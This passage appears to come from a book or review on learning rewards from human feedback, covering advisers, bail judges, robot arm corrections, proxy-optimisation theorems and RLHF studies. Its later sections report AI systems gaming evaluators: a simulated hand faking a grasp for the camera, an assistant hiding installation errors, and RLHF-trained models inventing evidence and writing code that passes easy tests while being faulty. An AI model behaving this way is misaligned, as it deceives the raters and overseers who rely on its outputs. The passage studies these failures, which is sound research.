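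People who act to change an outcome are harder to study than people who only predict it. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the swap test to college advisers, whose job is to improve students' prospects beyond what their records suggest. The advisers had also written notes on many of their meetings, which give some evidence of their reasons.

The data came from a randomised trial at Georgia State University, which began with 1,037 students who entered in 2016. Of these, 517 got ordinary advising. The other 520 got specially trained advisers who regularly reviewed their degree plans and used software that flagged students at risk. After four years, the second group had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

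The trial compared one whole package with another, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' own judgment. Schechtman and colleagues therefore looked within the group that received the package. After each meeting, the adviser had ticked which of 20 actions they had taken, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling. The researchers paired similar students, swapped their recorded actions, and checked whether this weakened the link between actions and later results. The results were a grade average of at least 3.5 that term and enrolment in the next. They also tested for negative links, because a good adviser may give the most help to students who are about to do badly.

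Five of the 20 actions passed the test after a correction for the number of tests. Working on a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a timetable was associated with staying enrolled. Asking the student to make an appointment, correcting a timetable, and raising problems with progress towards the degree were associated with lower grades. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the cleaned data, so the paper estimates that two thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

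That estimate is shaky. It counts every use of an action once the action as a whole passes the test, and all five passed narrowly, with corrected p-values between .039 and .050. The matching also used the current semester and students' characteristics at entry, such as high school grades and family finances, but not their university grades. An adviser who looked up last term's poor marks and called the student in could therefore pass the test using the university's own records.

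Schechtman and colleagues prove that even perfect matching would not show whether an action reflects expertise. By their definition, an expert action helps the student, and something outside the record explains both why the adviser chose it and why it helps. They construct two causal models that generate exactly the same data on actions and results, although only one involves expertise. An action can be associated with a good result because it caused the result, because something else caused both, or through a mixture of the two, and the data look the same in each case. For example, students who ask what to take next term are usually planning to come back, so recommending a timetable would be associated with staying enrolled even if the advice were worthless.

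The notes help decide between such explanations. One adviser chose classes in nearby buildings for a student with a health condition that made walking difficult. Other notes mention a student who was living temporarily with friends and family, and one who did not have the books and had not attended classes all term. The notes also help explain the negative links. Of the 166 reasons the researchers coded for asking a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, typically a meeting the student had missed or never booked. So the advisers were probably contacting students who were already in trouble, and the appointments were probably not lowering anyone's grades. A system that learned only from the ticked boxes could easily have inferred that they were.

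Missed meetings would be easy to add to a database. Other reasons would be harder to collect because there are so many of them. When advisers corrected a timetable, they cited the student's workload, trouble in a particular course, scholarship rules and credits earned elsewhere, among other things. A column for any one of these would capture only a small part of what the advisers knew.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

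In both of these studies, researchers had to infer where people were using something beyond the record. This is easier to see in bail courts that use an algorithm, because a judge who departs from its recommendation marks the case as an exception. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Before deciding, each judge received a report with the defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The law gave the judges the narrow aim of releasing most people while limiting missed court dates and new arrests.

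The judges overruled the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Checking these decisions is difficult because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for defendants in general. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against that judge's release rate, fitted a line, and read off its value at 100% release, which was 14.7%. Repeating this for defendants below each risk-score cut-off gave the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have had at any given release rate.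 They could then compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so that no judge gained an advantage by being strict or lenient.

On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. The study estimates that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or were arrested again, compared with an expected 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Most of these judges fit Dawes, Faust and Meehl's claim that people see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overriding a formula.

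The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This figure has a standard error of about six points, so the true share could be close to zero or more than a fifth. But the differences between judges were not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of .64 after an adjustment for statistical noise.

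Angelova and colleagues repeated Goldberg's comparison with modern tools to find out where the differences came from. They divided the judges into those likely to do worse than the algorithm and those with a better chance of beating it, then trained a model for each group to predict the judges' decisions from the information the algorithm had. The two models led to almost the same misconduct rates, so both groups were using the recorded information in much the same way. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came from the part of their decisions that the models could not predict.

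For the weaker judges, some of that part was plainly noise. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. The weaker judges were also harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct.

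It was much harder to identify what the better judges knew. Judges in this court usually decided from the written report before the hearing, so most of what they relied on was probably in it. The researchers added to their models many details from the reports that the algorithm did not use, including homelessness, the nature of the charge and warnings from court staff. The better judges had lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, and their predictable use of all this information accounted for 0.1 points of that, though these estimates are imprecise. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, but these answers are not nearly specific enough to give someone else a rule to apply.

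### Why detection is not enough for a learner

People's decisions can apparently reveal that they have private information, even when they give no reasons. An emergency doctor records only whether a patient is admitted, but the pattern of those decisions suggests that the doctor knew more than the nine features. The bail results suggest the same of a minority of judges. It is much easier, though, to detect that people have such information than to learn what it is.

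Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and 200 of them take blood thinners. The doctors admit exactly those 200, who turn out to be the only patients who need treatment. A swap test would detect the doctors' knowledge. A program that received the doctors' decisions along with the records could predict every outcome correctly. With only the identical records, it could do no better than give every patient a 20% risk.

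Collecting more rows of the same kind wouldn't help, because every entry would be the same whether the doctors were responding to a family history of bleeding or to how pale the patients looked. The data show that a consideration is missing, but not which one. To find out, someone has to ask the doctors, or guess what they noticed and start recording it.

This matters more for a reward model than for a hospital. A hospital can keep the doctor and use the score as a second opinion, and Alur and colleagues argue for that kind of arrangement. A reward model has to score new answers without a rater present. If the raters relied on context the model can't see, it lacks that information, just as the program does without the doctor's decision.

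Pooling many people's decisions also mixes reliable overrides with unreliable ones. In a dataset from the bail court, an override by a judge who had noticed something real would have the same label as one by a judge still reacting to another defendant's crime. Angelova and colleagues could begin to separate the two kinds because they had outcomes for the released defendants and knew which judge had made each decision. Without outcomes or judges' identities, a learner would have no way to tell which overrides to trust.

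## A robot arm corrected for something its reward cannot represent

The admissions, advising and bail studies examined decisions people had already made. When a system adjusts its objective after every piece of feedback, feedback given for a reason the system has no record of can also make the objective worse, by changing the weight of something else. This is easiest to see in a robot whose whole objective is a short weighted sum.

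In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) worked with a robot arm that carries a cup across a table while a person stands beside it. If the person dislikes the path, they push the arm. The push is the feedback, and like a choice between A and B, it does not include the person's reason.

### From a push to a new weight

The robot plans its path by minimising a cost, which is a weighted sum like the linear models of the clinicians:

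cost(path) = θ₁·Φ₁(path) + θ₂·Φ₂(path) + …

Each Φ is a feature of the path, such as the cup's height above the table added up over the journey, and each θ is the weight on that feature. The designers fix the list of features in advance, so the robot can learn only the weights. It treats a push as evidence about the weights the person has in mind:

1. The robot measures the force of the push on its joints.
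2. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, as a guess at the path the person wanted.
3. It works out the features of both paths and subtracts one set from the other.
4. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference, then plans a new path.

The third and fourth steps amount to one formula, in which α sets how fast the robot learns:

new θ = old θ − α·(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

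Suppose that height is the only feature on the list, the planned path has a total height of 30, and α is 0.1. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes it down, and the bent path has a total height of 24. The weight on height rises by 0.1 × (30 − 24) = 0.6. This increases the penalty for height, so the next path runs closer to the table, as the person wanted.

Now suppose the person pushes because the hot cup is passing too close to their body. Distance from people isn't on the list. Hardly anyone pushes in a perfectly straight line, so the arm also dips a little and the total height falls to 27. The weight on height rises by 0.3, so from then on the robot carries the cup lower, possibly just as close to the person as before.

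The formula has no weight for distance from people, so the robot can only attribute the push to the listed features that changed, even if the person pushed for another reason. If the push had been exactly horizontal, the height would have stayed at 30 and the robot would have learned nothing.

### Learning less from a push that fits nothing

The remedy relies on the fact that people don't usually waste effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down. A hard sideways shove that lowers the cup slightly would be a strange way to ask for a lower cup, so the person probably wanted something else. The robot therefore compares the actual push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the listed features:

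β̂ = k / (2·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push and k is the number of directions in which it can act. In a simplified arm with two directions, suppose only the downward part of a push affects height. A push of 3 units sideways and 1 down has a squared strength of 10, while the gentlest push with the same effect on height has a squared strength of 1. The difference is 9, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 9) = 0.11. A push of 1 unit down and 0.1 sideways gives 2/(2 × 0.01) = 100. A high value means a listed feature explains the push well.

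These numbers mean little without a comparison to pushes whose purpose is known. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm once to correct a particular feature: the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then calculated β̂ using different lists of features and found that it was significantly higher when the list included the intended feature. Pushes aimed at an unlisted feature still changed the listed ones appreciably, so the mistaken lesson about height is a practical risk.

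The robot uses these results to convert each new β̂ into a probability that the push concerned something on its list. It then multiplies the change in the weights by a factor that is smaller when this probability is lower. The factor also depends on how well the new weights fit the push, so the robot has to solve for the factor and the weights together. A factor of 1 gives the original rule, and a factor of 0 means the robot ignores the push. A factor of 0.1 would shrink the mistaken increase in the weight on height from 0.3 to 0.03.

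The main test was a user study with 12 participants who had never used the robot. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's list included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants did every task with both learning rules, without knowing how either worked. They first watched the faulty path and the desired one, so everyone was trying to teach the same thing.

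When the feature was missing, the new rule kept the features of the robot's path significantly closer to those of the desired path. Its weights also moved around less. When the feature was on the list, the two rules did not differ significantly on either measure. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule, including less need to undo their own corrections. But they did not rate the robot significantly higher on doing the task the way they wanted or understanding what they wanted.

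Those ratings make sense, because the remedy only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle can detect that something is missing and discount a push meant to correct the angle. But it can't identify what is missing, so it will go on tilting the cup.

### When the wrong feature fits

Even the detection can fail. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to just above a table, passing a laptop on the way. The features on the robot's list were efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop.

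When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights, as intended. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every combination of weights it considered, again as intended.

The researchers then changed the starting position so that some routes away from the body also led away from the laptop. From one of these routes, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The reward model that learned redness in place of size made the same kind of mistake. The method checks whether any listed feature can explain what the person did, and a feature that is merely correlated with the real reason can pass that check. Other participants took routes unrelated to the laptop's position, and combining all 12 demonstrations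 lowered the robot's confidence, but avoiding the laptop remained its leading explanation.

The robot also made the opposite error, having low confidence when the relevant feature was on its list. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's height at every point, so the ideal path by that measure drops the cup at once and then moves it along just above the surface. A single natural demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt to optimize any of the robot's features. Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing, or only that the designers' formula for a feature doesn't match how people move.

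Giving the robot a longer list of features, or a more flexible model, makes it harder to detect that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues note that the more hypotheses a system can represent, the more likely a wrong one is to fit. Reward models for language are among the most flexible. One that has learned to reward length may predict its raters' choices well, in which case checking how well it fits those choices would reveal no problem.

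### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot detects that its list of features is incomplete, it can prompt the person for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced a kind of lesson called a feature trace. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

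Along each trace, every position has more of the feature ("too close to the laptop") than the positions after it, so each pair of positions is a comparison. The average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which gives 39 × 38/2 = 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, as a reward model does, but its score measures a single feature because the person deliberately varies only one thing. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the original push, which it can now use to set that weight.

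In three tasks with one missing feature each, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than a method that learned from complete demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. The researchers also asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features in a simulator. Rewards built from these people's features still beat the alternative, even though the alternative had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. (An expert did supply the corrections that determined how to combine the features.)

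The researchers described the features that participants were to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can teach the feature behind their own push. Bobu and colleagues suspect that some features, such as comfort, are too abstract to trace with a robot's hand. The method also needs the relevant information in its input. The network received 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand. These are enough to learn distance from a laptop, but no number of traces could teach the robot to avoid wet paint. Even with only 27 numbers, the network picked up accidental correlations, and the researchers ended up giving it either positions or orientations, but not both. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), has people teach each feature separately before they teach the overall task.

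Language models can now extend the list of features more quickly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system called FLEX. The person types a complaint such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and a language model checks whether the existing features cover it. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It may then widen the feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and it removes features that seem irrelevant. Demonstrations still determine the weight of each feature.

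The researchers scored the resulting paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). In simple simulated tasks where the only problem was a missing feature, FLEX scored 1.00, as did ALGAE, an earlier system that can only add features. When the new feature also had to cover related objects, FLEX scored 1.00 and ALGAE 0.77. In a study with 12 people, participants rated FLEX higher for understanding their intent, though the researchers had again told them which preferences to teach.

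FLEX uses common sense to fill in what the person leaves unsaid. This works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. A person who minds stains on an old tablecloth more than a wet phone would have to say so. FLEX also uses the typed words only to decide which features matter. If someone tells the robot to stay even further away from the laptop, FLEX does not use what that implies about the feature's weight.

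The robot can also give too little weight to a feature on the list because the person was concentrating on something else. If someone busy keeping a cup upright passes a laptop at varying distances, the robot will infer that they don't care about the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot look for features that varied widely between demonstrations, name them, and request new demonstrations with those features in mind.

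They tested the requests on a real arm with 12 people. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without guidance, the extra demonstrations lowered it by 0.018. Watching the robot's own attempt first did not help. The gain is small, and the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. The robot can't ask about anything outside its list of candidates.

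### What optimisation does to an omitted feature

If nobody notices that a feature is missing, the system will optimise without it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the result. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A machine maximises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

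The paper's first theorem is that if this process converges, every uncounted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute, and raise the proxy further.

For a small example, let the true value be ln a + ln b, with a + b = 10. The logarithms mean that an extra unit of either attribute is worth less the more of it there already is. An even split gives the highest value, 2 ln 5 = 3.22. The proxy counts only a, and the starting point is a = 2:

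| a (the proxy) | b (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The proxy and the true value rise together until a = 5, so anyone checking the early results would have good reason to trust the proxy. After that, the proxy keeps rising through the rest of the table while the true value falls. By a = 8 the true value has lost all its gains, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero.

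The second theorem gives two conditions for a loss of any size. First, for any level of true value, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either needs more resources than are available or is worse than that level. Second, the lowest possible value of some uncounted attribute must be low enough. The example meets the first condition, and it meets the second because b can get as close to zero as we like.

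A floor under the omitted attribute can prevent the harm. If some rule keeps b at 4 or above, optimisation from the same starting point ends at a = 6 and b = 4, where the true value is ln 24 = 3.18, up from the original 2.77. The robot arm has such a floor because its planner rules out collisions, so the distance it ignores can't shrink below the point of contact, but this gives little protection to someone standing next to a cup of hot coffee.

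Compactness fails if the attributes are perfect substitutes. With a true value of a + b and the same budget, every split is worth 10, so neglecting b loses no value. But neglecting attributes can still reduce value when the true value is a plain sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose true value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the larger an attribute already is, the more of that limit each further increase uses. If none can fall below zero, an even split gives 5 each, for a total of 20. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement raises those two to 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

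That loss is limited but still serious. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong test for such cases. Compactness rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can do harm under those measures too. It also doesn't guarantee harm, because a floor may stop the decline in time. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If this condition holds, the first theorem implies that full optimisation leaves things worse than they started.

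In the two-attribute example with a floor of 1 under b, starting from an even split meets Neth's condition, because the best state with b = 1 is worth only 2.20. Starting from a = 2 with a floor of 4 does not meet it, and the proxy helps in that case. This condition is easier to apply than compactness because it only requires judging whether losing as much of the omitted attribute as possible would be worse than the status quo, whatever the gains elsewhere.

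All these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how quickly it gets there. A system that stops at a = 5 has done only good. The usual RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model is one way to stop early. The theorems also assume that the machine can trade one attribute for the other. In the earlier example of faulty programs, length and reliability increased together until padding added length without adding reliability.

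Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The machine could hold every uncounted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, this prevents all harm but also all progress, since a can't rise unless b falls. Alternatively, people could keep revising the proxy so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement under certain conditions, including that the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep up.

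Neth objects that revising the proxy in this way requires measuring how much each attribute matters, and people use proxies because they can't measure that. A more modest policy is to stop when things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This only requires someone to notice the decline, and a push on a robot arm can convey about that much.

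## A simulated backflip and a simulated grasp

The robot arm could only adjust the weights of features that its designers had listed. A neural network can pick up new features from people's choices, but those choices still depend on what people can see. In work that OpenAI and DeepMind published together in June 2017, choices between short video clips taught a simulated robot to do backflips, but the same kind of choices taught a simulated hand to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't.

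### Nine hundred choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters pairs of one- to two-second clips. A rater could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The software counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the rater couldn't compare. A reward model then learned to score each moment of movement so that the preferred clip would usually have the higher total. The researchers trained it using the Bradley–Terry formula, modified to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

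The backflipping robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg. After the researchers made 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. They also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, as OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes. Their formula multiplied a measure of backward roll by a factor that rose with height and two other quantities. It produced a backflip too, but a much less elegant one. Although the raters had no way to mention elegance in their answers, their feedback still conveyed some of that preference.

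The raters could convey what they wanted because a backflip is easy to see. A clip shows whether the robot turns over and how it lands, and the reward model's inputs described the same movements. The clips also came from the robot's latest attempts, so if the reward model had mistakenly learned to reward falling backwards, the robot would soon have produced a lot of falls, and the raters would have voted against them.

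Christiano and colleagues tested the value of these later votes by collecting all the votes at the start instead. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on forever.

Several robot tasks in the same study normally penalise large torques, meaning strong twisting forces at the joints. Raters watching a clip can't see torque directly, so the researchers dropped the penalty before comparing human feedback with the tasks' own rewards. This made the comparison fairer, but a robot trained this way could wear out its motors, and the raters would probably not object.

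### A hand in front of the camera

The simulated hand was supposed to pick up an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it appear to be grasping it. OpenAI did not report how many comparisons it collected for this task, but collecting more would not have helped.

Suppose that a hovering hand and a grasping hand look identical from the camera's angle, and that raters prefer either one to an obvious miss 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives both the same reward advantage over a miss. When raters compare the two with each other, they pick each half the time, so the estimated difference in reward is zero. More comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. Training is likely to find hovering first, because both behaviours earn the same reward and moving a hand in front of an object is much easier than closing its fingers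 around it.

In the grasping example, the raters lacked information, whereas in the earlier example of faulty programs, the reward model lacked information that the raters had. The simulator tracked the exact positions of the hand and the object, but giving those positions to the reward model would not have solved the problem, because the labels didn't depend on whether the two were touching.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene the raters saw, which made depth easier to judge. One of the researchers suggested in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that people might eventually give feedback in words or by pointing at parts of the screen. That would let raters convey more of what they notice, but raters who mistakenly think the hand is holding the object would not report the error in any format.

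### Raters who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a theory. In their model, a rater sees only some of what a system does and forms a belief about the rest. The rater then compares two outputs by their expected return under that belief, where the return is the total reward for everything that actually happened. With enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns this apparent return in place of the true one. (The result assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.)

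In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant first installs drivers for a graphics chip, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the chip. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the rater would rather know about it.

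If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. The table gives the average returns for a trusting rater when CUDA installs successfully half the time, and for a suspicious rater when it rarely does.

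| After the drivers, the assistant | True return (50% success) | Apparent return (50% suspicion) | True return (10% success) | Apparent return (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting rater, the best policy is to try CUDA with a normal log, but hiding errors looks better to the rater. Half the time the installation works, for a return of 11. The other half it fails, for a true return of −5, but the rater sees only the ambiguous log and estimates the return at −2. The apparent average is (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide its errors.

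Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define it using a policy's overestimation error, the average amount by which outcomes look better than they are, with all other outcomes counted as zero. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if both its overestimation error and its apparent return are higher. Here, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

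A more suspicious rater can prevent this. The assistant no longer gains by hiding errors once the rater thinks a silent log has more than a five in six chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA is unlikely to install. The assistant should then stop after installing the drivers, but the suspicious rater values the resulting log at only −4.4, while trying CUDA with a normal log averages −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure shows the rater that the assistant isn't hiding one.

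This is overjustification. A policy shows overjustification relative to another policy if both its underestimation error (the average amount by which outcomes look worse than they are) and its true return are lower. In the example, the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 and the true return from 1 to −2.5.

The main theorem is that deceptive inflation or overjustification must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy isn't among those that look best. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The policy that RLHF picks has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the policy it picks. That policy must therefore have more overestimation error or less underestimation error than the best one. More overestimation error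 together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation error together with a lower true return is overjustification.

Lang and colleagues assume that raters calculate expected returns from precise beliefs. They acknowledge that real raters don't do this. They regard the assumption as optimistic, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those that arise under it.

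### When the choices still determine the return

Ordinary RLHF treats the rater as if they had seen everything. If the developers instead knew exactly what the rater sees and believes, and built this into the training, the rater's choices would determine the true return in some cases but not in others.

In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. Both kinds of success have a true return of 11. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, the choices show only that their average return is 11. Returns of 21 for success with errors hidden and 1 for success with a normal log have the same average, so they would lead to the same choices in every possible comparison. A system that learned those returns would hide errors, because with a 50% chance of success it would expect (21 − 5)/2 = 8 from hiding them and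 (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 from a normal log.

A second example, which involves the programming language Python and its add-on NumPy, has no such ambiguity. Installing NumPy normally leaves no message unless it fails, so a silent log after Python is in place could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the assistant never tried. The rater can't distinguish these outcomes, but the value of the second can be calculated from outcomes the rater can identify. The difference in value between doing nothing and failing immediately is the penalty for a failure. Adding that penalty back to the value of "Python installed, then NumPy failed" gives the value of "Python installed, then stopped". The value of a quiet success can then be worked out from the value the rater puts on the silent log.

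In general, two sets of returns are indistinguishable if the average difference between them, under the rater's belief, is the same whatever the rater sees. Each return must also be the sum of the rewards for the states the system passes through. This requirement removes the ambiguity in the NumPy example because the same states appear in several outcomes.

Lang and colleagues tested the approach with simulated raters in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the rater's view found it in three of the four. They attributed one of those three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained in that case. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. But someone would still have to find out what raters believe when they see each log,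 and those beliefs will differ between raters.

### Confident answers and factual errors

A rater can read every word of a chatbot's answer and still not know whether it is true. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much this affects ratings. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Most of the texts came from four language models, and the rest were existing human-written texts. A different group marked each text for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repetition or stating something false.

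The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the error marks to the overall scores, much as Goldberg did with his clinicians. Refusals lowered the scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. Four error types, including harmful content, had no weight, but they were so rare in these texts that the study could hardly have detected any effect.

The low weight on factual errors has two possible explanations. The people who gave the scores may have noticed the errors and not cared much, or they may have missed errors that the other group found. Either way, a reward model trained on these scores would learn to score a false answer above a refusal.

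In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
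|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, although the researchers found errors about half as often in the cautious answers. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. People who give only an overall score have less reason to check.

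The researchers' own figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers per style for each type of error, or 300 across the five styles. The cautious answers were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither problem explains why the crowdworkers' marks went in the opposite direction.

Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of .68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises the score, because good answers may sound more confident. But a reward model can learn to favor an assertive tone from the correlation alone. Assertiveness, like the length of a program, is easy to increase without improving anything else.

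### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained to win people's approval. They used two tasks where they could check whether the model was right. In the first, the model read a story or article, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

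For the reading task, they trained the model once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model built from votes on the public site Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They noticed that people usually judged programs by running a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with people's judgments almost as well as those people agreed with each other.

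The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The readers had the passage, but it was usually far too long to read in the three minutes allowed. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
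|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. With the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. With the task-specific reward model, the readers did worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when judging the trained model's programs.

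After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and many faulty ones passed every test the evaluators ran. In one example, the evaluators' tests found errors in the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests for its problem, but none in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

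These tests had the same limitation as the camera in the grasping task. A correct program and one that fails only on unusual inputs both pass two easy tests, so they earn the same reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

### A dispute over missing text

The reading results may be weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passages. They received only the question, the possible answers and the argument, so they could not check whether an argument was true.

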